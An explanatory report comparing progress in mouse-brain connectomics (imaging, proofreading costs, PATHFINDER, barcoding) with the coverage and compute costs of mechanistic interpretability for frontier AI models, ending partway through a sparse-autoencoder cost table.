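# Can interpretability keep pace with growing AI models? A comparison with mapping the mouse brain

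## What is being mapped, and what would it mean to keep pace?

Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps nervous systems cell by cell and connection by connection. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, in terms a person can follow, how a trained model computes its output. Both fields analyze networks of very many small units. Both began with tiny networks and moved to larger ones, connectomics towards the mouse brain and interpretability towards frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The mouse brain stays the same size while researchers map it, but frontier models keep growing, and most of the comparison depends on that difference.

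### Mapping a brain

A neuron, or nerve cell, takes in signals through branches called dendrites and sends them out along a thin fibre called the axon. It passes signals to other neurons at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The first complete connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after years of tracing by hand. In *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), Abbott, Bock and colleagues argued for mapping the brain of a mouse, which has about ten million times the volume of the worm's. They expected this to produce roughly a million terabytes of image data. Finished maps have so far reached the fruit fly. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* presents the first connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with every neuron checked. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a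 win for neuroscience*, a press release from September 2026, gives the count as 166,700 neurons.

The stages of mapping a brain are much the same for any animal, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes them. Technicians chemically fix the dead brain to preserve its structure, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron's outline from slice to slice (segmentation), and people correct the software's errors (proofreading).

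The best worked example in a mouse is MICrONS, a project that mapped about one cubic millimetre of visual cortex from a single animal. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Staff worked in shifts around the clock for 12 days, watching a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 sections. Five automated microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images. Software detected 524 million synapses in these images. A hand check of 8,611 synapses showed that 96% of the software's detections were real and that it had found 89% of the synapses present.

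Axons were far harder to reconstruct. They are thin and long (the longest excitatory axon in the data is 18.9 millimetres), and the software tends to break them into fragments or fuse two cells into one. A proofreader has to join the pieces and split the fusions. Extensive axons took between 100 and 1,000 edits each, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions in a week. One cell can therefore take anywhere from a day to more than two weeks of work.

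### Mapping a model

A language model performs a long calculation on text. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The calculation runs through a stack of layers, and the numbers the layers produce for a particular text are called activations. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The hidden units of the MLP are the model neurons, and each produces a single number, its activation, at every position.

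*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into components and then try to work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a list of concepts and look for components that match them. Only reverse engineering leads towards a complete map, because the concept-based approach can't find components for concepts that aren't on the list.

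The obvious component to start with is the model neuron, but for years attempts to interpret individual neurons went badly. In an early image model, researchers found a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls starting a project at OpenAI that in 2023 rated about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

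The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. This is possible because of the geometry of the activations. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. At most 1,000 directions in that space can all be at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more can be at nearly right angles. If only a few concepts are active at any moment, the overlaps between their directions cause little interference.

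If superposition is right, the units to map are directions in the activations rather than single neurons. A feature is a direction that stands for one recognisable concept. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list, called the dictionary. The dictionary's width is the number of features in it.

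A dictionary only lists a model's parts. The wiring diagram consists of circuits, which show which features cause which others, and the output, on a given prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a relative of the SAE that can stand in for the model's MLPs, then drew graphs of how one feature influences another. In one case they gave a small 18-layer model the name of an invented body, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an open bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Each path runs through features that promote the first letter of its word, and the paths meet in a feature that promotes the whole string "DAG".

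In 2026 several groups argued again for studying single neurons. Cammarata now thinks the field misread the cat-and-car evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata treats this as a rough figure that depends on the choice of threshold. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what makes it fire. One neuron fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel writer John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language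 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

Features rest on the hypothesis that a direction in a model's activations can represent a single concept, which may not hold. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added to the model's activations. If the vector's direction represented one concept, changing its strength should not change the task.

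This disagreement affects how progress can be measured. Researchers can calculate what fraction of a model's neurons they have mapped, because the model's design fixes the total, but they can't do this for concepts because nobody knows how many a model represents.

### Throughput and coverage

Mapping throughput is how much of a system researchers can map in a year with the money, compute and labour they have. *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, an announcement by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that MICrONS took more than seven years of work by more than 150 scientists. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the piece they mapped, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director*. At the same rate, mapping the whole brain would take some 3,500 years, but the rate will rise because part of those seven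 years went into building tools that now exist.

Coverage is the share of the system that researchers have mapped, and a coverage figure means little unless its measure is named. In the MICrONS data, coverage differs widely from one measure to another. The counts in the table come from Bae and colleagues, and the shares follow from the 500-fold difference in volume and the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons.

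| Measure | MICrONS data | Share of a whole mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume imaged | about 1 mm³ | 0.2% |
| Neurons segmented as separate cells | 84,035 | 0.12% |
| Neurons with a proofread axon | 1,433 | 0.002% |
| Excitatory neurons proofread in full for one study | 85 | 0.0001% |

Coverage figures for the same block of tissue differ more than a thousandfold, and loose wording can easily hide this. Princeton University (2025), whose researchers did the segmentation, reported that people had proofread "a major portion" of the diagram, while fewer than 2% of the separately segmented neurons had a proofread axon. Much of the map is still usable because the software traced dendrites well, and 99% of the incoming synapses that it assigned to a cell were correct. For most neurons, though, nobody has checked where they send their signals.

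For a model, the simplest measure is the number of layers that have a dictionary. Many dictionaries describe a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues' dictionary covers the MLPs of every layer but does not explain attention patterns, so their graphs show what information moves from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" hardly appears in the graph, and the team suspects this is because it acts through attention.

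Another measure is the share of the model's concepts that have a feature. This is probably what most people would mean by a complete map, but the total number of concepts is unknown. The dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, ranged from 300,000 to 30 million features, and nobody can convert either number into a percentage of the model's concepts.

Researchers therefore often measure how much of a model's performance remains when they replace its activations with the dictionary's version of them. With the largest dictionary, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original in half of the test cases, which the team had chosen to exclude easy predictions. Such scores can make a dictionary look better than it is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a model's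 loss, the standard measure of its prediction error, falls more and more slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss can cancel most of the training. By this measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of 2024 at a single layer set a model back to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A dictionary could miss half of the features, or nine tenths of them, and still raise the loss only slightly. Another commenter in the thread added that the common "loss recovered" score compares the dictionary with deleting the activations, which makes the scores misleadingly high.

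The caution applies to neurons as well. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model's main MLP layers, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. By Bushnaq's argument, that 2.9% may reflect a large loss of capability. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in several ways. From the description alone, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. On the harder test of simulating the neuron word by word, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

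The most demanding measure is the share of prompts whose computation someone has explained. A model could have a dictionary for every layer and still have almost no explained prompts. Each graph by Ameisen and colleagues covers one prompt. Pruning removes about nine in ten of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that explanations so far typically cover only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

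### A fixed target and a moving one

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and that number will be about the same in 2040. Abbott and colleagues note that any mouse connectome will be unique, and that even genetically identical worms vary in their wiring. But the amount to map does not grow, so each neuron a proofreader finishes permanently raises coverage.

Developers replace a frontier model within months with one that has different parameters and is often larger. Ameisen and colleagues published their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. By December 2026, when *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described the same company's interpretability work, the model under discussion was Claude Mythos 5.2. A dictionary made for one model does not automatically describe the other. Coverage of the current frontier model can therefore fall even while researchers map faster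 than ever, which cannot happen with the mouse brain.

In this report, interpretability keeps pace if its coverage of the newest frontier model, on a named measure, does not fall from one release to the next. This does not require a full understanding of the model's mechanisms, which was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey reports that over the past year the team has turned to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months.

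### Where the comparison comes from, and where it breaks

Interpretability researchers have long described their field as a neuroscience of artificial networks. The fullest comparison is *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers. It compares the two fields because both study systems of millions or billions of units shaped for performance rather than transparency. It matches stimulating neurons in a living brain with switching off or overwriting activations in a model, and connectomics with tracing circuits across layers. Some of the paired methods are nearly identical. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept off a model's activations, as essentially the same method that brain-imaging researchers already used.

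The roadmap compares methods in more detail than speed. It estimates that the capacity to record from living neurons doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, compared with every 6 to 10 months for AI compute. The neuron figures cover recordings of activity, not wiring maps, and compute is only a loose guide to how much a model contains.

AI researchers start with the wiring diagram that connectomics researchers hope to reach after decades, because a model's developer already has it in a file. They can read every weight and activation of a model exactly, as often as they like, and can change any of them. Mineault and colleagues call AI interpretability "an ideal neuroscience" for this reason. Researchers still lack an account of what the model's wiring means. They will need one for the mouse too, and will have less information to work from, because electron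 microscopy, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, captures little of the molecular detail that sets the strength of a synapse.

A wiring diagram alone may not explain how a system works. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes an experiment on the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor in which researchers could inspect every transistor. Disabling certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong but not another game, so those transistors looked specific to Donkey Kong. In fact, they carried out generic operations that the other game didn't use. The same work argues that current interpretability methods lead researchers to repeat this mistake.

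This also changes what it takes to finish. A proofreader can follow an axon to its end and move on to the next cell, but a label on a feature or a model neuron is a claim about every text the model might process. Shone and Dunlap write that one reason the field once gave up on explaining neurons was that the explanations changed when researchers switched datasets.

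## What would a whole mouse-brain connectome cost, and how fast is the cost falling?

In 2023 Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. The goal was to finish in 10 to 15 years, and Wellcome expected manual proofreading to take more time and money than any other step. Researchers disagree about how far costs have fallen since, but most start from the plan's figures.

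### The 2023 estimate, stage by stage

Two later accounts break the estimate down. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) gives the figures for imaging and proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds registration (aligning neighbouring images) and segmentation. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit developing a rival method meant to remove most proofreading.

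| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 5 years, with about 20 electron microscopes running continuously |
| Registration and segmentation | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

The three stages would cost roughly $8 billion to $22 billion in total. Schons estimates that the whole project would take up to 17 years. The longest estimates for the three stages add up to 22 years, so the stages must overlap in the plan.

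Some of the published figures disagree. Payne writes that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, which is true if imaging is the only other expense. With registration and segmentation included, the share is about 87% at the low end of the cost range and 95% at the high end. Payne's chart also shows proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14–30 billion in total. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same Wellcome report for a proofreading bill of "upwards of $1 billion", one-seventh of the minimum Schons reports. Proofreading is the largest item in all of these estimates, but they vary enough that a range is better than a single total.

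Images of a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would fill about 500 petabytes, at one byte for every 10-nanometre cube of tissue. Payne, citing Wellcome, puts the cost of storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud at more than $1 billion. Hard disks to hold 500 petabytes would cost $5.5 million at the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte used in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024). Compression would lower the cost further, since one method shrinks electron-microscope images by up to 128 times without significantly worsening later segmentation.

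### How many hours does a neuron take?

A total of $7–21 billion would be $100–300 for each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. Wellcome estimates the labour at about 100,000 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 200 million hours, or just under three hours per neuron.

Three hours is much less than proofreaders have needed in practice. Using the MICrONS data, which cover a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading the local part of a single pyramidal neuron's axon takes about 40 hours. Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex. With outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour, that costs $400. Reconstruction services charge laboratories more, between $500 and $1,000. At 40 hours each, 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million person-years. This total is somewhat too high because pyramidal neurons are among the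 hardest cells to trace, and simpler ones may cost much less. But the 40 hours exclude the long branches that run to other parts of the brain.

The AI-safety roadmap by Mineault and colleagues takes a much larger labour figure of 0.3 to 1 million person-years, or 9 to 29 hours per neuron, from the same Wellcome report. Different wage assumptions probably explain the gap. Spread over 0.3 to 1 million person-years, the $7–21 billion pays $21,000 to $23,000 a year, or $10 to $12 an hour, which is close to the outsourced rate. Spread over 100,000 person-years, it pays $70,000 to $210,000 a year. The larger labour range is therefore consistent with the dollar estimate if the work is outsourced. The 100,000 figure is the headline number in Wellcome's own summary, where no wage or working speed is given to support it.

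This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but older measurements also support the larger range. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2019 project in which Motta and colleagues reconstructed a 90 by 90 by 60 micrometre block of mouse cortex in 4,000 person-hours, or about 120 cubic micrometres per person-hour. At that speed a whole mouse brain would take some 2 million person-years, so a figure of 100,000 already depends on methods much faster than those of 2019.

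### From the worm to the fly to the mouse

Researchers spent more than ten years in the 1970s and 1980s mapping the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by hand, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or some $5 million in total. They estimate that the cost fell to roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish.

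The fruit fly offers a cleaner comparison because two teams have reported their proofreading time. For the female fly brain, completed in 2024, *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, from the British government's research funder UKRI, reports 33 person-years of proofreading by a consortium of 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories, with help from volunteers. The brain has about 140,000 neurons, so each neuron took about 28 minutes. For the male central nervous system, published in September 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* records 29 expert proofreaders working over three years, an estimated 44 person-years. That is about 32 minutes for each of its 166,700 neurons. Both results are close to Schons's figure of 20 to 30 minutes per fly neuron.

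| Map | Date | Neurons | Effort or cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 | about $16,500 |
| Female fly brain | 2024 | about 140,000 | 28 minutes of proofreading |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | 84,035 segmented, 1,433 with a proofread axon | 40 hours for a pyramidal neuron's local axon |
| Larval zebrafish | proofreading under way in 2025 | whole brain | about $100 |
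| Male fly central nervous system | 2026 | 166,700 | 32 minutes of proofreading |

The worm-to-zebrafish series shows a 165-fold fall in about 39 years, which is 12% a year, or a halving about every five years. The fall was much faster for the fly, over a shorter period. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing 2018 work on the fly, report that tracing by hand took around 11.2 hours per neuron in early dense reconstructions. Six years later, the female fly brain took 28 minutes per neuron. That is a 24-fold fall, or about 41% a year, which is a halving every 16 months.

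Neither rate is safe to extend to the mouse. Worm, fish and mouse neurons take different amounts of work, so part of the fall from $16,500 to $100 reflects which animals researchers chose. Within the fly, the work per neuron stopped falling after 2024. The male team may have had a harder job, because its map includes the nerve cord and it set out to finish and annotate every neuron in the volume. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody can draw a precise historical trendline yet, because projects differ in image quality, computing power and what they set out to reconstruct. They want future projects to report errors and hours of human labour per cubic micrometre.

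The increase in difficulty from fly to mouse is also much larger than the yearly gains. Proofreading 70 million mouse neurons would take about 17,000 person-years if each took as long as a fly neuron, but a pyramidal neuron's local axon takes 40 hours, about 80 times as long. Schons puts the current price of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000 and calculates that a $1 billion mouse connectome needs an all-in price of about $10 per neuron. Dividing $1 billion by 70 million neurons gives $14. The price therefore has to fall 70- to 100-fold, which would take decades longer at the slower of the two rates above than at the faster one.

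### Software that proofreads

Proofreading is the largest cost because rare tracing mistakes add up along a long, thin axon. The software can break one neuron into pieces (a split error) or fuse two neurons together (a merge error). A one-millimetre axon passes through 50,000 images if the slices are 20 nanometres thick. If the software lost the axon once every 50,000 images on average, it would trace a one-millimetre axon without a mistake only 37% of the time, and it would make about 19 mistakes along the longest excitatory axon in the MICrONS data. Each split can detach every synapse beyond it from the cell.

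The largest reported gain comes from PATHFINDER, a system that Google researchers and collaborators described in 2025. It segments the images into fragments and generates many possible ways to join them. A separate model, with a wider view of the tissue, then scores whether each assembled shape is plausible. Schons explains that this model learned how real neurons branch and curve from thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it can reject joins that a person used to have to catch. On the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER's error rate was about a tenth of the previous best. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it raised proofreading throughput 84-fold, and Schons gives the speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

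These two numbers imply an earlier speed of 800 cubic micrometres an hour. At that speed, proofreading a brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 625 million hours, or about 310,000 person-years. This matches the bottom of Mineault and colleagues' range, which suggests that their range is also based on measured proofreading speed. At 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, the whole brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years, an average of about six minutes per neuron.

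| Basis of the estimate | Person-years to proofread a mouse brain |
|---|---|
| Speed of the 2019 cortex reconstruction | about 2 million |
| 40 hours for every neuron | 1.4 million |
| Mineault and colleagues, from Wellcome | 0.3–1 million |
| Wellcome's summary | about 100,000 |
| Fly hours per neuron | about 17,000 |
| PATHFINDER's reported speed | about 3,700 |

At $10 an hour, 7.4 million hours of proofreading would cost $74 million. At the $35 to $105 an hour implied by Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, it would cost $260–780 million. Even the top of that range is less than Wellcome's $800 million for registration and segmentation. The whole project would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.9 billion.

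That would be a different project from the one Wellcome costed, but the 84-fold gain is the best case, measured on high-quality images of one piece of cortex. A small volume contains few complete long axons, where errors accumulate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the gain as a step-change only if other groups can validate it and it carries over to other data. Their own conclusion is more cautious than a whole-brain estimate. They say the newest methods bring the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging and make cubic-millimetre volumes of mammalian brain affordable to reconstruct in full.

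Other evidence shows smaller gains. In a newer set of images from the mouse hippocampus, covering a tenth of a cubic millimetre, proofreading one type of pyramidal axon became about five times as efficient. Zanichelli and colleagues infer that proofreading a cortical pyramidal axon in a new dataset like MICrONS could cost around $80 instead of $400. Part of the saving would come from cleaner images, since missing sections and other imaging defects cause many of the errors that people must fix.

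RoboEM, an earlier tool, uses a neural network to steer along a fibre through the images while avoiding its membranes. Collins and colleagues report that its computing cost about 400 times less than paying people for equally accurate work, though both the software and the human annotators still made mistakes. RoboEM resolved split errors 3.5 times better than the leading segmentation method of the time.

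Merge errors need different tools. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes a package that turns each reconstructed neuron into a graph of its unbranched segments and uses the graph to find and correct merges. The package is designed for large datasets such as MICrONS and a similar block of human cortex. In the fly, *Autoproof* (2025) uses the shapes of fragments and the synapses on them to propose joins. It tests the method inside the workflow that human proofreaders use, arguing that a separate benchmark may not contain the same mix of errors, and adds some of the joins to the reconstruction automatically.

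General-purpose AI models may also take over some of this work. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests whether language models can proofread a connectome, using two large public datasets that people have proofread. It reports about 200,000 proofread neurons in MICrONS, but people had proofread the axons of only 1,433.

Every correction a person makes also becomes training data for the next program. Existing connectomes are therefore worth more than their coverage suggests, and the cost of proofreading could fall quickly once a few large volumes are finished. Zanichelli and colleagues expect corrections to keep improving the programs and are optimistic that AI will automate most of the work.

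### Barcodes instead of tracing

Another approach makes each neuron easier to recognise. If every neuron carried its own chemical label, software could match two pieces of the same cell even with a damaged section between them.

PRISM, E11 Bio's method, does this with proteins. Viruses carry genes for 18 different proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations. Researchers then embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water. This expands the tissue fivefold, which lets an ordinary light microscope resolve much finer detail than its usual limit of about 250 nanometres. Repeated rounds of staining show which proteins each piece of tissue contains.

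A mouse brain has far more neurons than there are codes, so about 270 neurons would share each code on average. This matters less than it seems, because the software mostly has to tell apart fibres that run close together, and two neighbouring fibres will rarely have the same code.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that, in a pilot on about 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single-colour method and matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. The light microscope also records which proteins are at each synapse, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

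Payne predicts that PRISM can cut the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least 100-fold. This is the developer's own forecast. Eliminating proofreading alone would reduce Wellcome's estimate of $8–22 billion to about $1 billion, an 8- to 20-fold saving. To reach 100-fold, imaging would also have to cost a tenth as much, as Payne expects from light microscopes, and segmentation would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper. All three changes together would bring the total to roughly $30–110 million.

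The schedule is just as tight. In December 2024, Payne planned to multiply the volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold every year and to reach a whole mouse brain within five years. The pilot covered 0.01 cubic millimetres. A mouse brain is 50,000 times larger, which takes almost five tenfold increases, so growth well short of tenfold in any one year would probably make the plan miss its deadline.

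Barcoding also faces biological obstacles. The best virus that can be injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. The proteins spread unevenly within a neuron, so the far end of an axon may show a slightly different barcode from the cell body. Zanichelli and colleagues judged in 2025 that whole-brain connectomics by barcoding wasn't yet possible.

Schons proposes combining swelling, barcodes and PATHFINDER to map a full mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. But elsewhere in the essay, Schons estimates that the first connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones tens of millions, if proofreading becomes essentially automatic. PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain came from electron-microscope images and PRISM's eightfold gain from barcoded light-microscope images, so the $100 million plan depends on combining gains from different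 kinds of data.

### How fast the microscopes are

If proofreading becomes cheap, imaging and segmentation will make up most of the remaining cost. Collins and colleagues compared published electron-microscope systems by how long each would take to image a mouse brain. The only cost they counted was the price of the microscopes.

| System | Price per microscope | Speed per microscope (mm³ a month) | Years for one microscope | Years with $100 million of microscopes |
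|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated transmission microscope (2020) | $250,000 | 0.028 | 1,500 | 3.75 (400 microscopes) |
| 61-beam scanning microscope (2024) | $4 million | 0.095 | 438 | 17.5 (25 microscopes) |
| Beam-deflection transmission microscope (2024, projected) | $500,000 | 0.3 | about 140 | 0.69 (200 microscopes) |

A transmission microscope sends its beam through a thin slice of tissue. The 2024 transmission design deflects the beam to image nine neighbouring tiles before moving the slice, so it needs only one-ninth as many mechanical movements. It images more than five times as much tissue per dollar spent on microscopes as the 2020 system.

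The fastest row is a projection. The microscope's designers estimated that four of them, running 65% of the time, would image one cubic millimetre in 37 days. At that rate, one microscope would take about 200 years to image the whole brain, and 200 microscopes would take one year rather than 0.69.

A single automated cutting machine built to the published design would need more than eight years to slice a mouse brain, though a wider blade could shorten this.

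Zanichelli and colleagues reach a figure close to Wellcome's by a different method. A 91-beam scanning microscope operated around the clock averages at most about 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second after allowing for downtime. Twenty such microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain at 10-nanometre resolution.

Wellcome's estimate for imaging may be too low, though. Twenty microscopes running continuously for five years would run for 876,000 hours in total, so $200–300 million is roughly $230 to $340 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such an instrument costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run. At those rates, imaging alone would cost between $0.9 billion and $4.4 billion. A dedicated facility that ran one job for years should have a lower hourly cost, but nobody has built one on that scale.

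Light microscopes could compete on price. In 2025 a team led by Tavakoli used a standard light microscope to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, after swelling the tissue about 16-fold. At that speed one instrument would need some 370 years for a whole brain. That is slightly faster than the $4 million scanning microscope in the table, because the light microscope covers the tissue with fewer, larger voxels. The study found its reconstructions about as accurate as those from electron microscopy. Whole brains would need faster optics, and the 370 years excludes the time needed to swell and stain the tissue.

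### What is under way in 2026

No team has yet imaged a whole mouse brain at the resolution needed to see its synapses. At lower resolution, a microscope called ExA-SPIM can image one, expanded threefold, in about 24 hours per colour channel. Researchers have used it to follow the long axons of sparsely labelled neurons, but its images are far too coarse to trace every neuron.

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the male fly map of September 2026 as the largest brain map to date. In the mouse, the largest volume with every cell segmented was still the MICrONS cubic millimetre as of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

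The main public programme is the NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS, which began in 2023 with $150 million over five years for 11 projects. That is less than 2% of the low end of Wellcome's estimate. According to Schons, the programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram by 2033.

Two of its projects aim for volumes about ten times the size of MICrONS. Harvard leads a $33 million effort, with Google Research and several universities, to image and proofread 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The project is expected to produce about 25 petabytes of data. Changes in NIH funding priorities appear to have hit it in early 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work seems to be continuing without NIH support.

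The Allen Institute received about $6.1 million in its first year to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of a loop that connects the cortex with deeper regions. It plans to use two 91-beam microscopes over five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, at least twice as many as in Wellcome's plan.

The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, UK, where the first worm connectome was made, has a grant to map larger brains. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* lists four aims, ranging from learning in the fly to sensation and movement in the mouse. The mouse work covers only certain regions below the cortex. The main purchase is the UK's first multi-beam scanning microscope.

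The zebrafish's brain is the most likely to be the next one mapped in full. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larva and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. According to Schons, the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, proofreading has taken the most work, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026.

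Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly connectome, has chosen not to scale up. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that instead of looking for another "Mount Everest" to map, he is building a pipeline for smaller, comparative projects that other researchers request because they have no access to the technology. These comparisons matter because individual brains differ.

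## How much compute does it take to break a frontier model into interpretable parts?

Most of the money in connectomics goes to turning images into traced neurons. Interpretability researchers need no imaging, so their first large expense is the computing that splits the model's activations into features. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, and the compute it needs depends mainly on how many features its dictionary must hold. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers can do without a dictionary.

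### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first choose where in the model to read. The largest projects of 2024 read the residual stream, a running total of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) read it at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They chose the residual stream partly because it holds fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to process. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) read it five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4.

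The researchers then run the model on a large body of text. At each token the chosen layer produces a list of *d* numbers, called *x*. The autoencoder consists mostly of two tables, each with *F* rows of *d* numbers, where *F* is the number of features. The first table, the encoder, gives every feature a score for this token, and a cut-off sets most of the scores to zero. The second, the decoder, holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds up the results:

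x̂ = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_F·w_F

Here *f* is a feature's score, *w* is its direction and *b* is a fixed offset. Training adjusts both tables, token after token, so that x̂ is close to *x* and few scores are nonzero.

Templeton and colleagues kept the scores sparse by training with a penalty that grows with the sum of the scores, but this also shrinks scores that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues used a method called TopK, which keeps only the *k* highest scores at each token and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no penalty and lets researchers fix the number of active features in advance.

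The procedure produces features without labels, so researchers work out what each one stands for afterwards, by looking at the texts where it scores highest and by changing its value. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, to the same bug in C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same typo in an English sentence. When researchers forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

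### The arithmetic of a dictionary

Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. Multiplying *x* by the encoder takes *F* × *d* multiplications and about as many additions, or 2*Fd* FLOP. The decoder takes another 2*Fd*. Training also requires working backwards through both tables to find how each number should change, which takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward calculation. The total is about 12*Fd* FLOP per token per layer.

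The example below assumes that *d* is 4,096 and that training uses 40 billion tokens, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4. The dollar figures assume a chip that sustains 3×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about a third of an Nvidia H100's peak speed, and rents for $2 an hour.

| Dictionary | FLOP | Numbers to train | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million features, one layer | 3×10²² | 140 billion | $60,000 |
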